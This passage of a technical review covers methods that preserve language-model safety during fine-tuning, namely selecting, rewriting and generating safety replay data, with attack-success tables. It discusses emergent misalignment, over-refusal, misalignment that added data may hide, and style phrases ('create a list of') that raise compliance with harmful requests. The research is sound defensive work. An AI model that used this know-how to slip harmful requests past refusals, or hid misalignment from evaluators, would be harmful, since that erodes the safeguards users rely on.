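This selection rule discards refusals of harmless requests, which should reduce over-refusal, but it also discards every example in which the model helps. A developer who uses it therefore has to add harmless requests with helpful answers separately.

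### Gaps in the model's own behaviour

The type of answer and the category of harm depend only on the example. *DataRx* also takes into account the model that will train on it. If a model already refuses to explain how to rob a museum, another example of refusing that request may teach it little.

In a simple first test of this idea, the researchers gave three models harmful prompts from Aegis, a public safety dataset, and separated the prompts that a model refused (easy) from those it answered unsafely (hard). They then paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, so that only the prompts differed. Training on the hard prompts gave a lower attack success rate than training on the easy ones for all three models. The self-mined hardness experiments in the previous section are consistent with this result.

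The full method replaces the two groups with a continuous score. It needs 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 with compliant answers as reference points. At each layer $l$, the developer averages the model's activations at the end of these examples to get a refusal centre $C_r^l$ and a compliance centre $C_c^l$. For any prompt $x$ and answer $y$, with activations $h^l(x,y)$, the refusal score over all $L$ layers is

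$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h^l(x,y),\,C_r^l\right) - \cos\left(h^l(x,y),\,C_c^l\right)\right].$$

The developer then has the model answer each candidate prompt and compares that answer, $y_{\text{model}}$, with the stored safe answer, $y_{\text{safe}}$:

$$\text{gap}(x) = R(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x, y_{\text{model}}).$$

The examples with the largest gaps go into the mixture. One of the top-ranked prompts asks how to deface Mount Rushmore. The stored refusal scores 0.140 and the model's own answer scores -0.100, a gap of 0.240. For a prompt about robbing the Louvre, the gap is -0.024 because the model already refuses slightly more firmly than the stored answer.

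The researchers fine-tuned each model on seven tasks, such as maths, medical questions and translation, and added safety data equal to 1% of the task data, or roughly 70 to 100 examples. They compared DataRx with random selection and with the rule of using only refusals, with equal numbers from each category. The figures are attack success rates, averaged over the seven tasks.

| Model | Safety data from | No safety data | Random | Equal categories, refusals only | DataRx |
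|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | 20.2 | 59.2 | 27.9 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Aegis | 20.2 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTails | 19.1 | 50.1 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Aegis | 19.1 | 13.8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | BeaverTails | 78.8 | 88.3 | 71.7 | 62.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Aegis | 78.8 | 37.8 | 30.0 |

(In the last row, 30.0 is the DataRx figure. The rule of equal categories and refusals only gave 32.9.)

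The paper's headline result is a drop on Llama from 59.2% with random BeaverTails examples to 13.7% with DataRx. Adding the random examples made the model far less safe than adding nothing. BeaverTails contains harmful answers as well as safe ones. In one of the lowest-ranked examples, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the stored answer goes along with the request. Most of the drop therefore comes from avoiding bad examples. Compared with no safety data, DataRx lowered the rate by 6.5 percentage points.

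Random selection worked fairly well with Aegis, the better pool. DataRx beat it by 3 to 9 points, and beat choosing only refusals, in equal numbers from each category, by 1 to 3 points. The pool often mattered more than the selection rule, since on Llama and Mistral, random Aegis examples beat the BeaverTails examples DataRx selected. Simple rules can also backfire. Picking the Aegis examples with the longest answers raised Llama's attack success rate to 53.7%, perhaps because long answers are less likely to be refusals.

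Task accuracy usually changed by less than about 2 points, although Mistral's score on maths word problems fell from 54.4% to 51.2% with the BeaverTails selection. The increase in over-refusal is more worrying, and the top-ranked examples suggest a reason for it. The score may partly measure bluntness, in which case the method would replace friendly warnings with refusals. For example, the model's low-scoring answer about Mount Rushmore begins by warning that defacing the monument is a bad idea and illegal, while the stored answer is a flat refusal.

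Easy examples can also help. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's supervised replay made Mistral much safer using only harmful requests that it already refused. Their safety data carried far more weight in the loss than DataRx's 1%, so choosing hard examples probably matters most when safety data is scarce. Choosing hard examples also makes sense only with supervised replay, since logit distillation would preserve the fault that led the developer to pick them.

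### Answers that become less likely in a misaligned model

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues chose examples from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a public collection of requests and answers (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2026). They wanted to prevent emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after narrow training.

Their rule compares the original, aligned model with several copies that the researchers deliberately misaligned. Let $L_{\text{al}}(x,y)$ be the aligned model's supervised loss on an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, averaged over the answer's tokens, and let $\bar L_{\text{mis}}(x,y)$ be the average of the same loss over the misaligned copies. The example's score is

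$$s(x,y) = \frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(x,y) - L_{\text{al}}(x,y)}{L_{\text{al}}(x,y) + \varepsilon}.$$

A high score means that a model becomes much less likely to give the answer once it is misaligned, so training on that answer should pull the model away from misalignment. The small constant $\varepsilon$ stops examples from scoring highly just because the aligned model's loss is close to zero. To imitate a provider who hasn't seen the customer's data, the researchers never used a misaligned copy trained on the dataset they were defending against. When defending against insecure code, for example, they used copies trained on bad medical, legal and security advice.

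Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals. Suppose that, with a misaligned copy, the loss rises from 1.0 to 1.3 on an ordinary answer and from 0.2 to 0.6 on a stock refusal. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the ordinary answer scores 0.3 and the refusal scores 2. The researchers noticed that these refusals led to more incoherent answers to general questions, so they removed every example with a word such as "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot" among its first ten words.

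They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 32-billion-parameter version on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of bad legal, medical and security advice. Each dataset had 5,400 training examples, and they added 270 selected examples, or 5% more (an $r$ of 4.8%). GPT-4o-mini then judged the models' answers to 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training topic.

Kaczér and colleagues compared this with several defences that need no added examples. One penalizes the model for departing from the original model's output probabilities on the customer's own data. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant, and omits this instruction afterwards. The table shows percentages averaged over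 the four datasets.

| Defence | 7B: broadly misaligned | 7B: incoherent | 7B: bad behaviour on the trained topic | 32B: broadly misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 |
| Random examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 5.2 |
| Selected, refusals kept | 2.3 | 17.0 | 36.4 | 11.3 |
| Selected, refusals removed | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 4.5 |
| Output penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 2.8 |
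| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 0.6 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 4.5 |

Randomly chosen harmless examples accounted for most of the reduction in broad misalignment, cutting it from 18.8% to 2.2% in the smaller model. Selecting examples by loss-gap score did no better than random choice until the researchers removed the refusals. After that, it beat random choice on all four datasets, though only narrowly on security advice (1.3% against 1.4%).

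The advantage is less clear on the larger model. With 5% added data, selection did better on code and medical advice but worse on legal and security advice. Keeping the refusals was clearly harmful there, at 11.3% against 5.2% for random examples. Selection did better when the added data was half the size of the task data, with 0.3% broadly misaligned answers against 1.0%. It improved coherence only on the smaller model.

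Each figure in the table comes from a single training run. A difference such as 4.5% against 5.2% could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 30.3% is far too large for that. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that mixing in harmless data can hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it, and standard questions like these 24 may miss the hidden misalignment.

Preventive steering had the lowest rate of broad misalignment on both models, but the researchers preferred selected data because they wanted a defence that still lets a model learn what the customer's data teaches. They treated bad behaviour on the trained topic as one sign of this learning. Mixing did best by that measure, but the 7B model with selected data still gave misaligned answers to 52% of the medical questions. A provider trying to prevent bad medical advice would count this as a failure.

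Their tests on harmless tasks are a better argument for mixing. In one, the model had to learn arithmetic with the symbols' meanings swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Accuracy on the three swapped versions was 30% to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning, 33% to 38% with selected data, and 0% to 1% with the output penalty. The penalty applies to the same prompts on which the model has to change its answers, whereas a penalty on separate safety examples would leave it freer to learn. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the output penalty did no harm.

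The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, alternating reinforcement learning batches with supervised batches of harmless examples. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a defence and to 91.3% with 5% harmless data, so mixing evidently didn't interfere with learning. With preventive steering at the strength used in the main experiments, accuracy fell to 38.3%. These figures are averages over three seeds on 100 problems. But the harmless examples were chosen at random, and the researchers measured only maths accuracy, so the test can't show whether selected data prevents misalignment that arises from reinforcement learning.

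Scoring adds little compute for a provider that runs many fine-tuning jobs. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates with a 7-billion-parameter model takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 GPU-hours for 100 fine-tuning runs.

### Keeping refusals or removing them

Pham and colleagues keep only refusals, while Kaczér and colleagues remove them. The two teams were trying to prevent different failures. Pham and colleagues tested models on openly harmful requests, where a refusal is the right answer. Kaczér and colleagues asked open-ended questions, where a good answer is coherent and shows decent values. A model that has learned to apologise and decline isn't much use for such questions, and a judge may well mark its answer as incoherent.

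The candidate pools also differed. Refusing a request to steal from Starbucks demonstrates safe behaviour, but Kaczér and colleagues describe their candidates as answers to harmless requests, so some of the refusals they removed may have been unnecessary. Pham and colleagues would have discarded those too.

Neither experiment shows that its choice of examples would work for the other purpose, because Kaczér and colleagues didn't measure compliance with harmful requests and Pham and colleagues didn't test for emergent misalignment. A developer who worries about both problems should include refusals of harmful requests and good answers to ordinary questions, then test for each problem separately.

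The wording of refusals in the training data affects how well they hold up under later fine-tuning. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful requests, answered either with stock refusals or with explanations of why each request was harmful. They then fine-tuned each model on 10,000 harmless examples with no safety data. On Llama-3-8B, the share of harmful answers rose from 41.9% to 79.8% in the version trained on stock refusals, and from 35.1% to 60.6% in the version trained on explanations.

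Explanations also gave the lower final rate on the other two models, but their effect didn't always fade more slowly. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose by 30 points after explanations and by 26 after stock refusals. It ended lower with explanations only because it had started at 28.8% instead of 49.3%. With either type of response, most of the harmful requests succeeded after the second round, so later updates still need rehearsal even when the safety examples are better worded.

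### Removing task examples instead

A developer can also leave the safety data alone and select from the task data. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn a weight $\sigma_j(\omega)$ for each task example $z_j$, choosing the weights so that a model trained on the weighted task data does well on a set of safe examples:

$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\left(\theta^*(\omega);\,z_i^{\text{safe}}\right), \qquad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;\,z_j).$$

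Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Solving this exactly would require training a new model for every set of weights, so SEAL adjusts the model and the weights together. It lowers the weight of a task example if a model that also has to fit the safe data fits that example poorly. The developer then drops the lowest-ranked examples and fine-tunes on the rest.

Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on 90,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, and kept the top 80%. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions with those of a model trained on all the examples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4 rated the SEAL model's answers better 69.3% of the time. The figure was 64.5% for mixing in safety data equal to 2% to 3% of the task data, and 77.3% for combining the two methods. For Merlinite-7B, the figures were 61.5%, 62.9% and 64.9%, in the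 same order.

Removing examples can reduce the inherent conflict between the task data and safety, while adding safety data can only offset it. When the task data is harmless, there is little to remove, and SEAL gained only about 1.5 points on average over ordinary fine-tuning. On the harmful instructions, dropping a random tenth of the data did slightly better than dropping the tenth that SEAL ranked lowest (53.5% against 52.6%).

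Training on less data can itself protect a model. When Shen and colleagues kept only 20% of the mixed dataset for Merlinite, choosing examples at random improved safety by 15.2 points, and choosing them with SEAL improved it by about 14.5. Learning SEAL's weights took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 16 hours for ordinary fine-tuning, though the developer can reuse the result for later models.

Other teams select data for the original safety training, before any customer's update. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 selected examples made reasoning models about as safe as a full set of 40,000. In *Pharmacist*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gain from selecting safety examples with a learned ranking. After they fine-tuned the safety-trained models on data that included harmful examples, 61% of answers were harmful when the ranking had been used to select 5,000 safety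 examples, compared with 65% when the 5,000 had been chosen at random.

Liu and colleagues also tested TaskVary, an earlier method that picks the safety examples least similar to the customer's task. On average, its harmful score was about 15 points higher than their own method's, which was considerably worse than random choice, at less than 4 points higher.

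## Matching safety examples to the format of the new task

Besides selecting safety examples, a developer can rewrite them to look like the new task's data, with the same layout and kind of instruction. This can matter because a model may learn one behaviour for chat messages and another for the task's format. Training on ordinary chat refusals would then protect against harmful requests only in chat.

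### One task item and one safety example

Suppose a company trains a model on multiple-choice science questions and mixes in a public safety dataset. The table shows a made-up example from each dataset, followed by two that the company could add.

| Example | Prompt | Answer in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Task item | Question: Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? A. Oxygen B. Carbon dioxide C. Helium. Reply with one letter. | B |
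| Safety example as stored | Write a text message from a fake bank that gets people to send me their password. | I can't help with that, because it would be used to steal from people. |
| Safety example rewritten | Question: I'm posing as a bank. Which message will get the most people to send me their password? A. Account locked B. Prize won C. Refund due. Reply with one letter. | I can't help with that, because it would be used to steal from people. |
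| Harmless look-alike | Question: Which message is most likely to be a scam? A. Your parcel has arrived B. Send us your password C. Your bill is ready. Reply with one letter. | B |

If the mixture contains only science questions and stored refusals, the model can fit both by giving a letter whenever it sees lettered options and refusing harmful requests everywhere else. Neither dataset has a harmful question with lettered options, so the mixed loss doesn't penalise the model for answering one. The refusal rewritten with lettered options adds that penalty, and the harmless look-alike keeps the model from refusing every multiple-choice question about scams.

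A model can carry the response format it learned in fine-tuning over to other kinds of prompts. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen models on multiple-choice questions, the models also replied to ordinary harmful requests with a single letter.

### Prompt templates

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence that safety erosion depends on format in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They varied the prompt template, the fixed text that an application puts around each user's message. In the main experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths problems with one template, then tested it with the same template or a different one.

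Using the same template for training and testing was usually the least safe choice, even when the template contained a safety prompt (standing instructions to be safe and honest). With Meta's recommended safety prompt in both, the attack success rate on 400 direct harmful requests rose from 0% to 18.1%. The rate was 1.1% when the researchers trained without the safety prompt and added it only for testing, a strategy they named "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". Maths accuracy with this strategy was 30.0%, compared with 33.5% with the prompt in both. A safety prompt that accompanies thousands of maths problems probably becomes part of the task's format and loses its connection with refusing.

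They also mixed in the 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues, most of which are single-sentence requests. To see whether the protection extended to the task's format, they had GPT-4 write 100 prompts that start like a maths problem and end with a harmful request. In one, Billy works out how much beer to buy for a party, then wants a post urging his friends to compete at drunk driving. The table gives attack success rates in percent for models trained and tested with the same template.

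| Template | Harmful requests | Before training | After maths | After maths with safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Direct | 2.8 | 11.0 | 0.3 |
| Plain chat | Written like maths problems | 4 | 22 | 14 |
| Alpaca's | Direct | 4.8 | 46.4 | 1.3 |
| Alpaca's | Written like maths problems | 4 | 41 | 13 |

The safety data brought the rate for direct requests below its starting level, but the rate for maths-like requests was still more than three times its starting level. A developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded that rehearsal had worked completely.

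Besides having a different layout from the safety examples, the maths-like prompts are longer, the harmful part is hidden at the end, and each is a request for a social media post that encourages something dangerous. Lyu and colleagues did not try adding refusals of maths-like requests, so their experiment shows the gap but not whether matched examples would close it.

### Rewriting the safety examples

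*Mimicking User Data* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), later published as *Do as I do (Safely)*, proposed a method called Paraphrase for companies that fine-tune closed models on customers' data. The company shows a language model the customer's prompts, has it rewrite each safety example to match the prompts' format and style, and mixes the results into the training data. The researchers compared Paraphrase with adding no safety data, adding the examples unchanged, and adding the ones with the longest answers. They tried mixing rates from 1% to 50%.

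Paraphrasing the safety examples was the most effective of these methods against customers who had restructured a task dataset to encourage obedience while keeping it harmless-looking. The case for paraphrasing is much weaker when the task data is plainly formatted. Models trained on that data complied with none of the harmful instructions even without safety examples, so paraphrasing could not improve the result. On a separate set of harmful questions, unchanged safety examples did better than paraphrased ones.

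*DataRx* disputes Eiras and colleagues' conclusion that well-meaning customers are unlikely to make a model harmful by accident when they train it on a specific task. Raising the learning rate tenfold, from 0.00002 to 0.0002, made safety erode much more on most of its seven tasks. The higher rate also generally improved task accuracy, so an ordinary customer has a reason to choose it. Mistral, the least safe of the three models at the start, became substantially less safe even at the lower rate.

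Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested matching more directly in *When Style Breaks Safety*. They rewrote harmless Alpaca instructions in six styles by adding a phrase such as "Create a list to" or "Write a poem to". They then trained on 10,000 examples of one style at a time and tested harmful requests in the same style. Their method, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples (an $r$ of 0.5%) that begin with the same phrase. The table shows the change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attack success rate from its starting value, in percentage points.

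| Defence | List | Poem | News | Legal | Shakespeare | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +28.0 | +39.4 | +34.2 | +56.7 | +13.2 | +36.0 |
| Safety prompt at test time only | +2.0 | +11.2 | +17.2 | +31.0 | -26.8 | -4.0 |
| Ordinary safety examples | -3.2 | +16.6 | +4.5 | +9.6 | -6.9 | -1.7 |
| Paraphrase | -2.2 | +22.4 | +7.3 | +8.6 | -4.9 | -2.4 |
| SafeStyle | -3.6 | -1.5 | -8.2 | -8.6 | -34.0 | -8.4 |

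Ordinary safety examples were enough for lists and code but left poem requests well above their starting rate. SafeStyle kept every style at or below its starting rate. The differences were larger on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, where legal-style training raised the rate by 44.5 points with ordinary safety examples and lowered it by 6.4 points with matched ones.

Paraphrase did no better overall than leaving the safety examples unchanged, probably because it imitates the task data only loosely, while SafeStyle inserts the exact phrase that appears in both the training data and the test. The test therefore suits SafeStyle unusually well. For Alpaca and Dolly, where instructions come in many styles, GPT-4o worked phrases common in the task data into the safety examples. SafeStyle's advantage over ordinary safety examples on these datasets was only 0.6 to 5.8 points across three models.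 The main comparisons also leave out over-refusal, so the large drops could partly come from the model refusing too much in the trained style.

Adding a safety prompt only at test time, which had worked well on Llama 2, was unreliable on these newer models. After training on Dolly, Qwen2.5's attack success rate rose 37.6 points from its starting value with this strategy and 29.5 points with no defence.

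Xiao and colleagues also suggest that style affects safety before any customer updates the model. Of 36 chat models, 32 gave more harmful answers to the original requests in seven benchmarks than to versions with the style phrase removed. Mistral Nemo, for example, refused the bare phrase "chemical warfare agents" but complied when asked to create a list of them. The comparison is not entirely fair, because "create a list of" also turns the phrase into a request. However, the effect persisted in a separate experiment where the researchers added their own style phrases.

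### Matching on seven ordinary tasks

*DataRx* compared stored and rewritten safety examples on more realistic tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the seven tasks, for models trained using safety examples from Aegis. For the last column, the model about to be trained first rewrote the stored safety answers in its own words.

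| Model | No safety data | As stored | Paraphrase | Answers in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1 | 13.8 | 9.6 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8 | 37.8 | 30.1 | 39.9 |

Paraphrasing lowered every model's average by 1.4 to 7.6 points. On Mistral, it did as well as DataRx's own selection method (30.0%). The benefit was clearest on the three multiple-choice tasks, where paraphrased examples beat stored ones in all nine comparisons. After training on medical questions, for instance, Mistral's rate was 16.3% with paraphrased examples and 31.9% with stored ones. On code, paraphrasing hardly changed Llama's rate and raised the rates of the other two models, with Qwen's rising from 3.2% to 18.6%.

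The test requests were ordinary harmful ones from public benchmarks, not harmful medical questions with lettered options. Matching therefore seems to do more than close a gap in the task's format, although nobody has established what else it does. Paraphrase also looked far better with BeaverTails, cutting Llama's rate from 59.2% to 20.5%. But that is no lower than the rate without safety data, and much of the drop may have come from Llama 2 replacing harmful answers in the dataset with safe ones as it paraphrased them.

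A developer who uses matched examples should keep some ordinary chat refusals as well, and test harmful requests in both formats.

### Rewriting the task answers

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, changed the task data instead. Before training, they gave the model each instruction with the dataset's answer as a reference, and asked it to write its own response. For maths problems, they kept the new response only if its final answer matched the reference, and otherwise used the original answer. They then trained the model as usual on the rewritten dataset.

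Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave safe answers to 99.8% of direct harmful requests, where an answer counted as safe if it contained typical refusal wording. Training on Dolly with its original answers lowered this to 81.7%, while training with rewritten answers lowered it only to 96.4%. The figures for Alpaca were similar. Rewriting helped less on school maths, where 87.1% of answers were safe after training with rewritten answers, compared with 82.1% with the originals. It did not reduce maths accuracy, which was 34.4% with rewritten answers and 31.9% with the originals.

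This agrees with Fraser and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own answers to Alpaca and Dolly questions does less damage than training on the datasets' answers. The maths result suggests that rewriting can't replace safety data, but the two can be combined, because rewriting changes the task loss and safety data adds a safety loss.

Rewriting answers in the model's own words is less promising for safety data. In the Aegis comparison above, using rewritten safety answers gave a higher attack success rate than using the stored ones on all three models. A model that refuses weakly may also write weak refusals when it rewrites the answers.

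### When the original safety data resembles the task

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that safety lasts longer when the original safety training data does not resemble the later task. This appears to conflict with matching safety examples to the new task's format.

They gave the pretrained Llama-2-7B instruction and safety training, drawing the safety data from a pool of 7,774 harmful prompts with Llama-2-Chat's answers. To measure similarity, they recorded the model's internal activations at the last token of every example and calculated the average cosine similarity between each safety example and the new task's data. They built separate models with the 5,000 most similar safety examples, the 5,000 least similar and 5,000 chosen at random, then fine-tuned each model on the task. The table gives the percentage of harmful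 answers after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the rate was about 7% for all three models and 3.3% for the model trained on the full pool.

| Later training | Most similar 5,000 | Random 5,000 | Least similar 5,000 | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| Alpaca with safety examples | 27.7 | 23.0 | 17.3 | 21.7 |
| Conversation summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
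| Conversation summaries with safety examples | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The abstract reports a reduction of up to 10.33%, meaning percentage points, and the version published in 2026 repeats the figure. With safety examples mixed into Alpaca, the rate was 27.67% for the most similar data and 17.33% for the least similar, a relative reduction of 37%. Without those examples, the gap was 5 points. The paper also shows a larger gap of 20 points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 after training on summaries.

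Many of the gaps are small and could be due to chance, but their direction is consistent. On Llama-2-7B, the least similar data gave the lower rate in all 12 comparisons on harmless tasks, though there was one reversal on explicitly harmful data. On Llama-2-13B, the models trained on the most similar data were already less safe before the task, so a difference in durability explains only part of the later gap.

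The results don't justify discarding similar examples. When the later training included no safety examples, the full pool gave a lower rate on both tasks than the 5,000 least similar examples. Hsiung and colleagues instead recommend that a provider with several safety-trained models choose the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's data.

### Why both findings can hold

Hsiung and colleagues changed the data that originally taught the model to refuse, which was no longer present when task training began. Studies of format matching instead change the safety examples mixed into task training.

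A constructed example shows how similarity can be harmful in one case and useful in the other. Let $w$ be the model's weights, starting at zero, and let $a$ and $b$ be directions of length 1 on which the task and a certain kind of refusal depend:

$$L_{\text{task}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a^\top w - 1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{safety}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(b^\top w)^2.$$

Training on the task alone moves the weights only along $a$ and ends at $w = a$, where the safety loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a^\top b)^2$. This loss is 0.02 when the overlap $a^\top b$ is 0.2 and 0.32 when it is 0.8. Training on the task alone therefore does more damage to refusals that share more with the task.

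Now suppose that refusals in the task's format have an overlap of 0.8 with the task, while chat refusals have none. Task training never raises the loss on chat refusals, so rehearsing them doesn't change the weights, and the loss on refusals in the task's format still ends at 0.32. Because of the overlap, task training does raise the loss on refusals in the task's format, so rehearsing those produces a gradient that corrects the weights. Their loss falls to zero without raising the task loss, because some $w$ satisfies both objectives.

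Separate experiments support each half of this account. Hsiung and colleagues tested the effect of the original safety data, including when ordinary safety examples were mixed into the later training. Xiao and colleagues tested matched rehearsal, but on finished chat models whose original safety data they did not control. It is an inference that the two effects share a mechanism, and that a developer could combine dissimilar original data with matched rehearsal and gain from both. The two teams also measured resemblance differently, one by internal activations and the other by prompt wording.

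Evidence is mixed on whether the original safety data should differ from the new task. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, TaskVary's dissimilar safety examples did worse than random ones. This may be because their customer data included harmful examples, but the advantage Hsiung and colleagues found for dissimilar data mostly held on harmful data too. The evidence is therefore stronger for matching rehearsed examples to a narrow, uniform task than for choosing original safety data that differs from it.

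## Generating safety data when the original is unavailable

Even when a model's weights are public, the data used to train it to refuse requests is usually private, so most developers who fine-tune the model have to mix in substitute data.

A replay example consists of a prompt and an answer. A developer can take prompts from a public dataset or have a model write them. The answers can come from the model as it was before the update, from a stronger model, or from a process that corrects the model's mistakes. Training on the model's own answers can at best preserve its behaviour, while corrected answers teach it something new.

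### Self-Synthesized Rehearsal

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* describes a three-step method that generates replay examples for each earlier task when a model learns several tasks in sequence.

1. The developer shows the base model (the version with only pretraining) two examples of the earlier task, and the base model writes a third. Different pairs and orders give different results. The researchers use the base model because fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's ability to continue a pattern.
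2. The latest version of the model writes a new answer to each generated prompt, replacing the base model's answer.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the examples into 20 groups, and the developer keeps those nearest the centre of each group.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on five tasks one after another, including question answering and translation, with 2,000 examples each. The average final score over three task orders was 19.0 without replay and 50.3 when they replayed 10% of the real data from each earlier task. Replaying the same amount of generated data instead gave 52.2, close to the 53.1 from training on all five tasks at once.

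Generated data probably beat real data because the latest model wrote the answers. When the researchers kept the real prompts but had that model rewrite the answers, the scores also rose above those for real data. Fraser and colleagues likewise found that training on a model's own answers does less damage. Skipping the second step lowered the scores, but replacing the clustering with random selection did not.

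The method still needs a few examples to imitate, but they don't have to come from the original training set. New examples of the same task gave a score of 52.5, while original examples and prompts without answers each gave 52.6.

The researchers did not measure safety, and they warn that generated examples may contain unsafe content. The second step would be essential for safety data, because a base model has never learned to refuse and might write a harmful request followed by a helpful answer. The developer would rely on the latest model to replace that answer with a refusal.

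### Letting the model write the user's message

A chat model's template contains markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. Developers usually introduce these markers after pretraining, when they train the model on conversations. If a program supplies only the marker that opens the user's turn, the model writes a plausible user message.

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this trick to generate 4 million instructions from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They then had the same model answer each instruction it had generated. A thousand examples cost about $0.12 with the smaller model and $1.10 with the larger one.

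The data was good enough to train a useful assistant. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3-8B on 300,000 examples from the smaller model and compared it with Meta's chat version. The new model won 48.6% of comparisons scored by a GPT model, after a correction for answer length, where 50% would be a tie. It was much weaker at school maths. A version trained on filtered data solved 52.2% of problems, compared with 71.7% for Meta's model.

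In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked how closely such data resembles the original. They used OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training data. They generated a million examples with the 13-billion-parameter version and searched 939,000 real fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each.

Some of the generated examples were near copies of the training data. In one, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and changed only the wrong answer options. The two versions were 70% similar when compared by characters, but scored 0.986 out of 1 when compared by meaning. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching characters misses at least 90% of the data that a model reproduces in this way.

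However, the model reproduced some training examples far more closely than others, especially those that resembled its pretraining text or appeared in many variants. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted examples, it scored 60.5% on the general knowledge test MMLU, compared with 61.2% after training on the real data. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 50.3%, compared with 66.2%. The researchers suspect that the extracted data contained too few examples of precise instruction following. It could also contain too few refusals, and none of the eight tests would have detected this.

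Xu and colleagues' data suggests that refusals are scarce. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of it, mostly for specialised advice on subjects such as medicine or finance. Violent crime accounted for 0.001%, or about 30 of the 3 million examples from the smaller model. The classifier may have passed harmful requests that the model refused, so the true number of refusals could be higher. Even so, a developer who replayed 1,000 random examples would probably be training the model on general helpfulness and very little refusal.

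The usual quality filters could make this worse. Xu and colleagues suggest using a reward model's score to remove poor answers, and they give refusals as an example. Most of their ready-made filters also favour the longest answers, and refusals tend to be short.

### Asking for requests the model would refuse

Fang and colleagues' method, GR-SAP, uses the model itself to generate replacement safety data. Its prompt tells the model that it refused a request because of concerns about a named subject, such as animal abuse or cybercrime, and asks it to repeat the request. The researchers write the start of the model's reply, ending with an opening quotation mark, so that the model continues with the request. They did this 512 times for each of 38 subjects, which gave 19,456 candidate requests. The model then answered each request in a new conversation.

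Three filters remove weak requests. The first uses a small language model to measure how predictable each request is, and discards the most and least predictable 5%. The second removes near-duplicates, and the third removes requests that have little to do with their subject.

WildGuard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, then checked the answers and flagged fewer than 10% of them. The researchers kept the requests behind the flagged answers and obtained new answers by adding a note after each request saying that it was harmful and the model should refuse it. Generating and processing the data took about 13 minutes per model on one H100 GPU.

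They fine-tuned four models on each of five tasks: two kinds of maths problem, sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical questions. Safety data made up 10% of the mixture, or about 720 to 1,020 examples. Half of these were revised examples, provided there were enough. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on four sets of test requests, averaged over the five tasks and three runs of each.

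| Safety data | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.60 | 3.73 | 12.39 | 37.25 |
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| BeaverTails | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Aegis | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| GR-SAP | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

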